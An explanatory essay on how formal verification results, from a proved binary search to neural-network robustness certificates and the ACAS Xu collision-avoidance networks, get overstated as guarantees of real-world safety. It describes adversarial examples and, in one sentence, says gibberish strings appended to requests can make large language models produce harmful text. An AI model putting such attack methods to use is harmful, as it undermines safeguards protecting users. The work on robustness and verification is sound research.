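# How formal verification results get misreported as guarantees of real-world safety

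## What is a formal verification result, and what is it about?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with software, to show that a model of a system satisfies a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The specification is a precisely written property, such as that two crossing traffic lights never show green together. Engineers apply the method to processors, operating systems, cryptographic code and, more recently, neural networks. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credited Alan Turing with proving a small program correct in 1948 and John von Neumann with another early proof, both by a method that Robert Floyd generalized in 1967.

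### One small program

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list much as a person finds a name in a phone book. The program keeps two markers, low and high, at the ends of the part still to be searched. It checks the entry halfway between them, moves one marker to rule out the half that can't contain the target, and repeats until it finds the target or has nothing left to search.

A specification for a program that searches a list might require it to stop and return either a position that holds the wanted entry or, if no position does, the answer "absent". The proof also needs an assumption, which is a condition accepted without being checked. Here it is that the list is in ascending order.

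The proof is short. Its key statement is that if the wanted entry is anywhere in the list, it lies between low and high. This is true at the start, when the markers enclose the whole list. It stays true after each round because the list is in order. If the middle entry is too small, so is every entry before it, and the program can safely drop that half. Each round also shrinks the stretch between the markers, so the program must stop. If the stretch becomes empty, the wanted entry is not in the list.

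Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in this way, tested it, and published it in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it had a bug, and that his own version in the standard Java library had carried the same bug for about nine years. The fault is in the line that finds the middle, (low + high) / 2. This line is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000, the sum wraps round to −1,194,967,296, half of that is −597,483,648, and the program tries to read an entry at that negative position. Java halts with an error; in C the result is unpredictable. Triggering the bug takes a list of roughly a billion entries, a size that was inconceivable in the 1980s but, Bloch noted, common at Google by 2006.

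Bentley's argument holds for integers with no upper limit, but the machine's integers had one. Such mismatches are common enough that Cousot (2015), a founder of program analysis, complained of colleagues who verify models that nobody has checked for validity. These models use real numbers where the machine uses rounded ones, and their arrays are infinitely long.

A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, can give three answers. It can report that the property is proved, or it can produce a counterexample, a case in the model where the property fails. It can also return "unknown" because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse, which leaves open whether the property holds. In Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, a worked example for a verification library, the verifier checks Bentley's midpoint line with 32-bit integers and reports that the addition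 can overflow. Bloch's repair computes low + (high − low) / 2, which never exceeds high, so the overflow cannot occur.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. Soundness is a demanding property, but it doesn't depend on whether the model matches the real system. A sound verifier that worked with unlimited integers could have reported Bentley's original program as proved, and the result would have been correct for that model.

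### The conditional, and the four links to safety

Every result of formal verification has the same form. If the assumptions *A* hold, then the model *M* satisfies the specification *S*:

*A* ⇒ (*M* ⊨ *S*)

The symbol ⊨ stands for "satisfies". Nothing in the formula refers to a physical machine, and the word "safe" does not occur in it. Suppose that a hospital uses the repaired binary search to look up drug doses in a table. To get from the proof to the claim that patients receive the right dose, someone has to establish four further links:

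1. The model matches the system. The computer's integers, its memory and the translated program all have to behave as the model describes.
2. The specification captures what people mean by safe. If a drug has two rows, one with last year's dose and one with this year's, the search may return either and still meet its specification.
3. The assumptions hold in use. A clerk who adds a new drug at the bottom of the table destroys the order, and the search can then miss a row that is there.
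4. The verified part determines the outcome. The search can return the right row from a table with a misprint in it, or a nurse can set the pump wrongly.

The proof of the search establishes none of these links. Some of them could in principle become theorems about a larger model, but that model would also have to match the world. In practice people support the links with tests, inspections and experience. The logician Jon Barwise drew a similar line in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), an article for mathematicians. He separated the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which includes the program's surroundings and users. He thought the correctness of the system was far harder to establish, since a model of the users may have to cover what they believe about the program and what they want from it. He attributed many faults in finished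 software to situations that its builders did not anticipate.

### What observation can and cannot refute

Toby Murray, who worked on security proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel, and the security researcher Paul van Oorschot explain how proofs differ from claims about real-world security in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (2018). They start from an old distinction in logic. Deductive statements concern abstractions and follow from axioms by rules of inference, while inductive statements concern the world and rest on observation. The claim that a system is secure is inductive, however many deductive proofs support it.

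An observation can show that a sound proof does not apply, but it cannot refute the proof, because the proof is not about anything observable.

The main example is two lines of C. The program checks whether a number *i* is smaller than the length of an array, and reads the *i*-th entry only if it is. One could model this code and the processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data, and prove that the code can alter only the parts of the cache that its own variables may occupy. Most engineers would have taken this as a fact about real processors until researchers published the Spectre attack in January 2018. Many modern processors predict the result of the check, continue before it finishes, and cancel the work if the prediction was wrong. By then the cancelled read has left a trace in the cache, even for values of *i* far outside the array, and an attacker may be able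 to use such traces to learn secrets. The theorem is still true of the model, but it is false as a statement about these processors.

In a row-hammer attack, an attacker repeatedly accesses one row of cells in a memory chip, which can flip bits in neighbouring rows without writing to them. Models of programs rest on the assumption, usually unstated, that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. A row-hammer attack can therefore defeat a verified system even though its proof remains valid.

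An engineer can add speculative execution to the model and prove the theorem again. Murray and van Oorschot grant this, but point out that next year's model may need to include some other exotic processor feature. They also sort assumptions by who can do something about them. Some are conditions that the operator can enforce, such as switching off a device. Others are expectations about what an attacker can do. The rest, which they call domain hypotheses, concern things outside anyone's control, such as whether hardware performs to its specification. Row-hammer showed that one of these hypotheses is false for many memory chips.

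Proofs are still useful. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier summary by van Oorschot and Cormac Herley, that a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. After a sound proof about the search, a reviewer can stop rereading its loop and check the table. But the reviewer has to know what the assumptions are, which is harder than it sounds. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that it took about a person-week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to lecture on it.

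### Forty years of argument

People have argued about what proofs show about programs since the 1970s, and much of the argument was about overstatement. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that verification was bound to fail. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, and that nobody would do this for a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program. They also argued that because what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, the step from one to the other must be informal. They imagined a programmer whose verifier prints "VERIFIED" and who therefore has a formally correct program, but still does not know how reliable or safe it is. They feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe that a system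 cannot fail remove the safeguards that would have limited the damage. Their example was Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

Replies appeared within months in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters. One defender of verification conceded the informal step but said that the field had already taken it into account. This correspondent distinguished whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification is what the users wanted, and wrote that only the first question can be settled by proof. Programmers who do not know a program's limits can find them by reading the assumptions, the correspondent argued. A verified program will do exactly what its author specified, so the surprises to expect are ones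 the specification failed to rule out, such as posting a cheque for $0.00. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist then at SRI International, answered in the same collection that a program without a demonstration of its correctness is like a conjecture in mathematics. In a later note on that *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport credited the critics with excellent observations but accused them of staging a contest between sensible engineering and a view held only by the most naive verifiers, while admitting that there were quite a few such verifiers.

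Program verification lost both funding and students because of the critique, according to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science. The critique's forecasts have not held up well. De Millo and colleagues argued that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question and that no real-life program would ever pass one. Researchers have since verified whole operating-system kernels, and *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) describes the progress of automated theorem proving in the summer of 2026 as fairly astonishing. Their logical point still holds, because somebody must decide what to prove even when a machine can write the proof in minutes. As proofs become easier to produce, more of them will reach readers who have never studied one.

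James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, reopened the argument in 1988 with an article titled "Program Verification: The Very Idea". Fetzer argued that a proof can establish an algorithm's properties with certainty because an algorithm is an abstract object, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, so people can know how it will behave only with some uncertainty. Ten researchers answered in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that this was a straw man, since no one in the field had published a claim to absolute certainty about hardware. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the field's founders, had made that claim in their writings, and that the article was meant to stop people from pursuing verification in the belief that it guarantees performance, not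 to call verification useless. Fetzer also named Avra Cohn, who had worked on the proofs for the VIPER chip, as a verifier who understood the difference between proof and guaranteed performance.

Barwise found that both sides had confused a mathematical model with the thing it models, an error he called the Fallacy of Identification. He argued that verification is applied mathematics, like the mathematics used for bridges or orbits, and that its conclusions about the world are as good as the fit of its models. This seems right, and it means that Fetzer was correct that verification can't provide certainty about a real system, while his ten critics were correct that it is still useful.

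The dispute over exaggerated claims for proof also included a small misreport. Fetzer's article quoted Hoare as saying that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be found from its text by deduction, and Barwise copied the quotation. A reader, Richard Dudley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then pointed out that it left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Fetzer told Barwise that an earlier draft had marked the gap with an ellipsis, which somehow dropped out. The omission made Hoare's claim look more absolute than it was.

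### How a result turns into a misreport

A statement misreports a verification result when it leads its audience to believe more than the theorem and the evidence for the four links support. Leaving out a condition is enough to do this, even if everything the statement says is true. The person at fault may be a researcher, a vendor, a journalist or a reader, and the original paper often states every condition.

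It is accurate to say that if integers are 32-bit and the table is in ascending order, the search in the hospital's program returns a row for the named drug or reports that there is none. There are four common ways to make this statement inaccurate.

The simplest way to misreport a result is to drop an assumption, here the ascending order. Murray and van Oorschot cite a workshop report's claim that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". A summary could easily omit the parenthesis, leaving a guarantee that no proof can provide.

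Another way to misreport a result is to widen the property, so that "returns a row for the drug" becomes "returns the correct dose". Security results are easy to misreport this way. Experts who call a system secure tend to mean that it withstands an attacker with specified powers, but Murray and van Oorschot observe that other people take this to mean it withstands every attack.

A writer can also report that the hospital has verified dosing software when the proof covers only one search routine in that software.

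The last way is to extend a result from the inputs examined to all inputs. If the verifier had examined the search only on the hundred tables that the hospital keeps today, "it works on any table" would be a guess about the rest. Few people would make that mistake with a hundred tables, but it is much easier to make with a neural network. The usual result for a network covers small changes to each input on a fixed list, while the network will be used on inputs that were never on that list.

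## What does a robustness certificate for a neural network establish?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration below a given size can make a neural network misclassify a particular picture. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel, and returns the name of a class. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a well-trained network give a wrong answer by changing those numbers too slightly for a person to notice. In the best-known case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes the network answer "gibbon". These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Engineers built defences, but attackers got round most of them, so some researchers began to look for proofs.

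### One input and one distance

The property behind a certificate is local robustness, which Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define as follows. A network *F* is locally robust at an input *x*, for a distance ε, if

for all *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε: *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*)

A robustness certificate establishes that the network assigns every input within ε of *x* the same class as *x*. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess this kind of property.

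The double bars stand for a distance, and interpreting a certificate requires knowing which one. Under the maximum distance, written ℓ∞, each input value may change by up to ε, and all of them may change at once. An ε of 8/255 lets every value in a picture change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Under the straight-line distance, written ℓ2, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

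The definition compares the network's answer at *x*′ with the network's answer at *x*. The correct answer does not occur in it.

### A certificate worked out by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
*y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network classifies an input as A if *y* is above zero and as B otherwise. For the input (0.8, 0.2), *h*₁ is 0.6, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is 1.2, so the classification is A.

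Could a change of up to 0.1 in each input turn that into B? Trying out points can't settle the question, because there are infinitely many of them. Interval bound propagation settles it by carrying whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. *x*₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and so does *h*₁.
3. *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
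4. *y* is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6 and at most 2 × 0.8 − 0 = 1.6.

The score stays above zero over the whole range, so the network has a certificate at (0.8, 0.2) for ε = 0.1, provided the verifier has no bugs and accounts for rounding errors.

With ε = 0.25, the same steps put *h*₁ between 0.1 and 1.1 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on *y* is now 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the method returns "unknown". Yet the network is robust at this distance, since the true minimum of *y* is 0.2. *h*₁ falls to 0.1 only at the corner (0.55, 0.45), while *h*₂ rises to 0.5 only at (1.05, 0.45). No input does both, but the method keeps only the two separate ranges, so it cannot rule out that combination.

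Cutting the square into strips at *x*₁ = 0.675 and *x*₁ = 0.8 and repeating the arithmetic on each gives lower bounds of 0.075, 0.2 and 0.2. All are positive, so the network can be certified for ε = 0.25 after all. The strongest verifiers combine sharper bounds with this kind of cutting, which is called branch and bound. But a picture has thousands of inputs rather than two, and the number of pieces can become enormous. Mangal and colleagues note that deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take impractically long on some networks.

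The certificate for ε = 0.1 covers only a square with sides of 0.2 around (0.8, 0.2). The input (0.5, 0.7) lies outside it. There *h*₁ is 0, *h*₂ is 0.2 and *y* is −0.2, so the network classifies it as B. Knowing how the network behaves near that point requires another certificate.

Another method bounds how steeply the score can change. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains that if the score changes by at most *K* per unit of straight-line distance, the answer cannot change within |*y*|/*K* of the input. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid *K*. For the small network, *K* is √2 × √5 ≈ 3.16 and the radius is 1.2/3.16 ≈ 0.38. This radius happens to be exact, because the score reaches zero at (0.68, 0.56). In deep networks the product is usually far too large and the radius shrinks to almost nothing, which is why Hu and colleagues build their networks from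 layers that preserve distances.

Because the same *K* applies to every input, it can also help establish a property of the whole network. A network that uses two classes has a boundary between them, and inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close, so its answer can't stay the same around every input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual solution, which is to let the network abstain. A network is globally robust for a distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same class or abstains on at least one. This definition covers inputs that nobody has listed in advance, but it requires only consistency, so a network that answers "panda" to every input satisfies it.

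### Certificates from noise

Interval methods need access to the inside of a network and struggle with large ones. Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. This vote is a new classifier, the smoothed one. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a theorem about it in 2019, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate. If the winning class comes up with probability *p*A and the runner-up with probability *p*B, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within a straight-line distance of

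*r* = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The theorem works because a small shift of the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote can't change much.

With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64, on a scale where each brightness value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over them, each can move by 0.64/√150,528 ≈ 0.0017, which is less than half of one brightness step. If the attacker changes only one value, it can move by 163 steps.

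Nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, so the certificate holds only with a set confidence. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) estimates the probabilities from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts a 0.001 risk of a misleading estimate. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports certificates for 500 images at 99.9% confidence each. If errors were independent and as frequent as that confidence level allows, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the 500 radii is too large. The real figure is probably lower because the estimates are conservative, but calling any such list "proved" still slightly overstates the result.

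The theorem also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over the network's predictions, and not to the network itself. If a company certifies the smoothed classifier but ships the bare network because voting takes many times more computation, its product has no certificate.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarize the certificates for a fixed test set as certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated distance. If 960 of 1,000 test images meet both conditions, the certified accuracy is 96%.

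This number is an estimate from a sample. With 1,000 images chosen at random, its 95% margin of error is 1.2 percentage points either way, and it applies only to further images drawn in the same way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, includes a network that recognises German road signs with 96.45% accuracy. Its accuracy falls to 88.17% on Belgian signs of the same kinds and 81.50% on Chinese ones. These are ordinary accuracy figures, but a certified accuracy measured on German signs would be no better a guide to results on Chinese signs.

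Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier's limits as well as the network's robustness. An image counts against the network if the network misclassifies it, if an attack on it exists, or if the verifier runs out of time. One network in the contest report has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on another 14.33% of the images. The share that is both correct and robust could therefore be between 60.3% and 74.6%. The share of images that withstand every attack tried is instead an upper limit, which falls when someone invents a better attack.

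The table lists some of the best results published in 2025 and 2026. CIFAR-10 contains very small images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes.

| Images | Permitted change | Kind of certificate | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in every value | certain | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | certain | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
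| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance 36/255 | certain | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance 0.5 | 99.9% confidence | 61.4% | *Robust Representation Consistency Model* |
| ImageNet | straight-line distance 36/255 | certain | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | straight-line distance 1 | certain | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | straight-line distance 0.5 | 99.9% confidence | 64.0% | *Robust Representation Consistency Model* |
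| ImageNet | straight-line distance 1 | 99.9% confidence | 51.2% | *Robust Representation Consistency Model* |

Not all of these results are records. A rival smoothing method reached 64.6% on ImageNet at distance 0.5, a lead of three images in a test set of 500. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.37 points over earlier ReLU networks and notes that SortNet, a specialised design, does better than its method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a new state of the art for straight-line distances, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), by Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, reports results that match or beat earlier ones. The leading method changes often, but the overall level of performance is steadier. Researchers can certify correct answers for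 roughly a third of the test images when every value in a tiny picture may shift by up to eight steps.

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three uses of the phrase "certified defence". It can mean that the developers trained the network with robustness in mind, that they measured its certified accuracy on a test set, or that the finished system checks each new input and declines to answer if it can't produce a certificate. Only a system with this running check gives users a guarantee about the input they submit. A certified accuracy of 96% on a test set doesn't, because their input was not in that set.

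### What the verifiers proved in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. In the main part of the 2026 contest, the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 94% of all tasks, proving the property in 59% and refuting it in 35%. Of the 3,164 tasks it decided, 1,982 ended in a proof and 1,182 in a counterexample. A verifier scores ten points for either a proof or a valid counterexample, which is the right way to count in a contest between verifiers, because finding a real flaw is part of a verifier's job. The organisers' table for the combined count is headed "Num Instances Verified", so a writer could easily misreport the 94% as the networks' success rate. The mistake would be the writer's,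 since Ladner and colleagues print both numbers.

The 59% does not measure how robust networks are, either, because the people who propose the tasks want hard ones. For one set, the proposers discarded images on which they could find an attack and images that a simple method could already certify. Many of the networks are also small. Almost a third of the tasks concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the vision transformers, a scaled-down version of a common modern design, have fewer than 80,000. The contest includes a network with 138 million parameters, but only in 18 tasks.

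### Wrong answers can have certificates

Suppose that the input (0.5, 0.7) in the small example belongs to class A, but the network classifies it as B. Interval bound propagation with ε = 0.05 puts the score between −0.3 and −0.1, so the certificate for class B is valid even though the classification is wrong.

Cullen and colleagues base their critique of certification on this point. A certificate gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the network puts in a different class. Researchers often describe this as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the network classified the original input correctly. Researchers know the right label for every image in a laboratory test, but nobody knows it when the network is in use. The critique's extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with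 a probability of 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would give every input a certificate with a radius of about 0.34, even though the classifier's answers would be worthless.

A certificate also does not show that an input is free of tampering. If an attacker pushes an image well past the boundary between two classes, the wrong classification receives a certificate.

The critique concedes a limit to this objection. Suppose the attacker can change a picture by at most ε, and the picture that arrives has a certificate for ε. The original then lies within the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer, and the attack did not affect the answer. A certified answer can therefore be wrong only if the network was already wrong about the original or the attacker changed the picture by more than the certified distance. Exceeding that distance is not difficult when the radii are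 as small as those in the table.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by marking out regions not worth searching. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. They also worry that someone who hears that a network has "guaranteed" robustness may see no need for other security measures, and that the result may be "more security theater than actual security". This is the Titanic effect that De Millo and colleagues feared. Cullen and colleagues blame their own research community for using words such as "certified defense" and "guarantee" to describe a narrower result than most readers will assume.

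### Changes that the distance leaves out

The ImageNet certificates in the table stop at a straight-line distance of 1. A thin haze that brightens every value of a 224 by 224 picture by 20 steps moves it about 30. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value there by half the full range moves it about 17. A person would still recognise the object in both pictures, and the network might too, but the certificates don't establish that it would. Turning a picture by a few degrees looks like a slight change but is large in both distances, because the pixels along every sharp edge jump from dark to light or back. Cullen and colleagues name rotations and shifts as attacks that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover.

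Researchers can write specifications for such changes, and VNN-COMP includes several. One set of tasks covers tiny movements of a camera in a room, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Another set covers handwritten digits that lean to one side. A second network generates these digits, so the proof covers only the digits that this network can draw, which may not slant the way people's handwriting does.

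The contest's road-sign tasks show how little a true claim of robustness can cover. The proposers picked three test images for each of three networks and five sizes of change for each image, for 45 tasks in total. If a verifier proved all 45, someone could write that it had "verified the robustness of traffic-sign recognition". But the proof would cover only nine pairs of image and network, and it would not cover fog, stickers or any change of more than 15 brightness steps.

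### Why certify small changes at all?

Mangal and colleagues set out the main objections to this kind of certificate in 2023. It assumes an attacker who can make only small changes to an input but can adjust every pixel at will. That attacker is too weak, because real attackers aren't limited to small changes, and also too strong, because adjusting every pixel takes complete control over the input. The researchers added that few companies use certified defences. They asked whether the problem still deserved the effort and concluded that it did.

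They mainly argue that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for using a network where security matters. If invisible noise changes a network's answer, the network can hardly be trusted to handle visible changes. For example, a network that copes with rotation in practice must also get slightly noisy versions of a rotated picture right. On this view, a certificate rules out one known way to fail, and a counterexample is reason enough to reject a network.

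Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can replace the distance with what people really care about. The ideal specification would cover every picture that a person would still call a stop sign, but no one can write that as a formula, and a proof needs a formula. De Millo and colleagues made much the same point against program verification, but Mangal and colleagues treat it as a reason to accept an imperfect stand-in, because the alternative is to have no proof at all.

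The strongest argument for certificates is that a sound one covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the certified distance. No amount of testing can do this, and networks that survived every known attack have repeatedly failed against later ones.

Beyond security, Mangal and colleagues regard robustness as a step towards networks that rely on the features people would consider relevant. A network that recognises dogs by the tennis balls next to them may score well on a test set, but it relies on the wrong feature. The researchers doubt that larger networks and more data will be enough to make networks robust, since attackers can get even large language models to produce harmful text by adding a string of gibberish to a request.

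None of this contradicts Cullen and colleagues, who argue that robustness to small changes is necessary for security. The critique is that such robustness is not sufficient, and both claims seem to be right. Someone who repeats the argument for necessity as a claim of safety is misreporting it.

The defence is less convincing on accuracy. Mangal and colleagues argue that a network can in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify all at once if the classes lie far enough apart. In practice, networks with certificates are still less accurate. Hu and colleagues' best ImageNet network for distance 36/255 classifies 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, and their best for distance 1 classifies 41.0%. An ordinary vision transformer used for comparison in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* gets 81.35%. The network with certificates could well be the less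 safe choice where attacks are rare and ordinary mistakes are dangerous.

The answer also depends on the system around the network, because a classifier seldom works alone. In a vehicle, for example, it may recognise obstacles while other software decides when to brake. Mangal and colleagues say the effect of a network's robustness on the larger system is relatively unexplored, but they cite early analyses of camera-guided machines in which a more robust network made the whole system provably safer.

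## Does verifying a network show that the system around it is safe?

A proof about a network alone covers what the network outputs for certain inputs. The safety of the machine it steers also depends on how the machine moves and on the network's later outputs. Researchers therefore distinguish open-loop properties, which concern one input and one output of a controller, from closed-loop properties, which concern how the controller and the physical system affect each other over time. The best-documented example of the difference is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

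### A table squeezed into 45 networks

Large airliners must carry a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Engineers designed ACAS X as its successor, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than three megabytes.

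The system has 45 networks and chooses which one to run based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height (nine steps, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network gives each advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

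*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier for networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle, and tested it on these 45 networks. Reluplex searches for a counterexample to a property, and proves the property if it can show none exists. Each of the 300 ReLU units in a network is either on or off, so checking every combination could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex temporarily lets the units hold inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

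Two of the ten properties look like this in plain words:

- If the intruder is close, straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network does not output "clear of conflict". "Close" means 1,500 to 1,800 feet, and both aircraft must be flying at 960 feet per second or more. Katz and colleagues checked this on 42 networks and proved it on all of them. They left out three that run when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from being at the same height.
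- If the intruder is far away, the network outputs "clear of conflict". Here the intruder must be 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees off the nose, and flying within a third of a degree of the opposite heading. Katz and colleagues checked and proved this on one network, which runs when the aircraft are at the same height and the last advisory was "clear of conflict".

The researchers ran 171 checks across all ten properties and got 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. One counterexample confirmed that a network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already shown, and they planned to retrain that network. The other 35 were violations of a single property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the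 previous advisory.

In the paper's introduction, the researchers themselves slightly overstate what they proved, though the paper includes everything a reader needs to correct them. Their example of a proved property is that the networks always issue "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The appendix has two properties of this kind, but the researchers checked each on only one network, and only for intruders within a very narrow range of headings. On 35 other networks, Reluplex found inputs with an intruder more than ten miles away for which "clear of conflict" was the worst-scoring advisory.

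### A correct advisory can come too late

The first of the two properties does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a head-on collision, though it sounds as if it does. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same height, so if the two aircraft are already at the same height, every encounter the property covers ends in one, whatever the network outputs.

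The property is still worth checking, because a network that output "clear of conflict" in that situation would be faulty. But the property covers only a single advisory. Even an aircraft with plenty of time isn't necessarily safe, because a new advisory arrives every second, often from a different network, and can undo the effect of the last one.

Katz and colleagues did not claim that verifying the networks showed the system around them was safe. They called the networks an early prototype and suggested proving, in future work, that following the advisories avoids collisions.

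### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether two aircraft that start out of range, more than 60,760 feet apart, can come within 500 feet of each other at the same height while one follows the networks' advisories.

Their method works backward from near-collisions. It divides all possible near-collisions into small groups, by position, speed, heading and last advisory, and computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier positions. If the networks would have output a different advisory, that history is impossible and the search drops it. Otherwise, the search goes back another second. A group is harmless if the search drops all its histories. If one history reaches back to a point beyond the system's range, the search has found a path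 to a near-collision.

To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. Rounding changes the system, so they replayed each suspected collision on the original networks without rounding.

They also assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft turns instantly and exactly as instructed, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions make a collision stronger evidence against the system, because noise or a slow pilot can't have caused it. But they weaken a proof of safety, which doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

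The first search split the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and usually found a path to one within a minute. The original networks also failed on the replay. In one case, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the slower aircraft is already clear of its path and would have avoided a near-collision without the advisories. The networks' advisories turn the aircraft right, keep it turning for most of a minute, and bring it within 254 feet of the intruder.

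Another case lasts 159 seconds and involves a fairly slow intruder. A few seconds before the end, the advisory flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder's direction passes directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the failure. A proof of local robustness around either input would not cover the other, because the two are numerically far apart.

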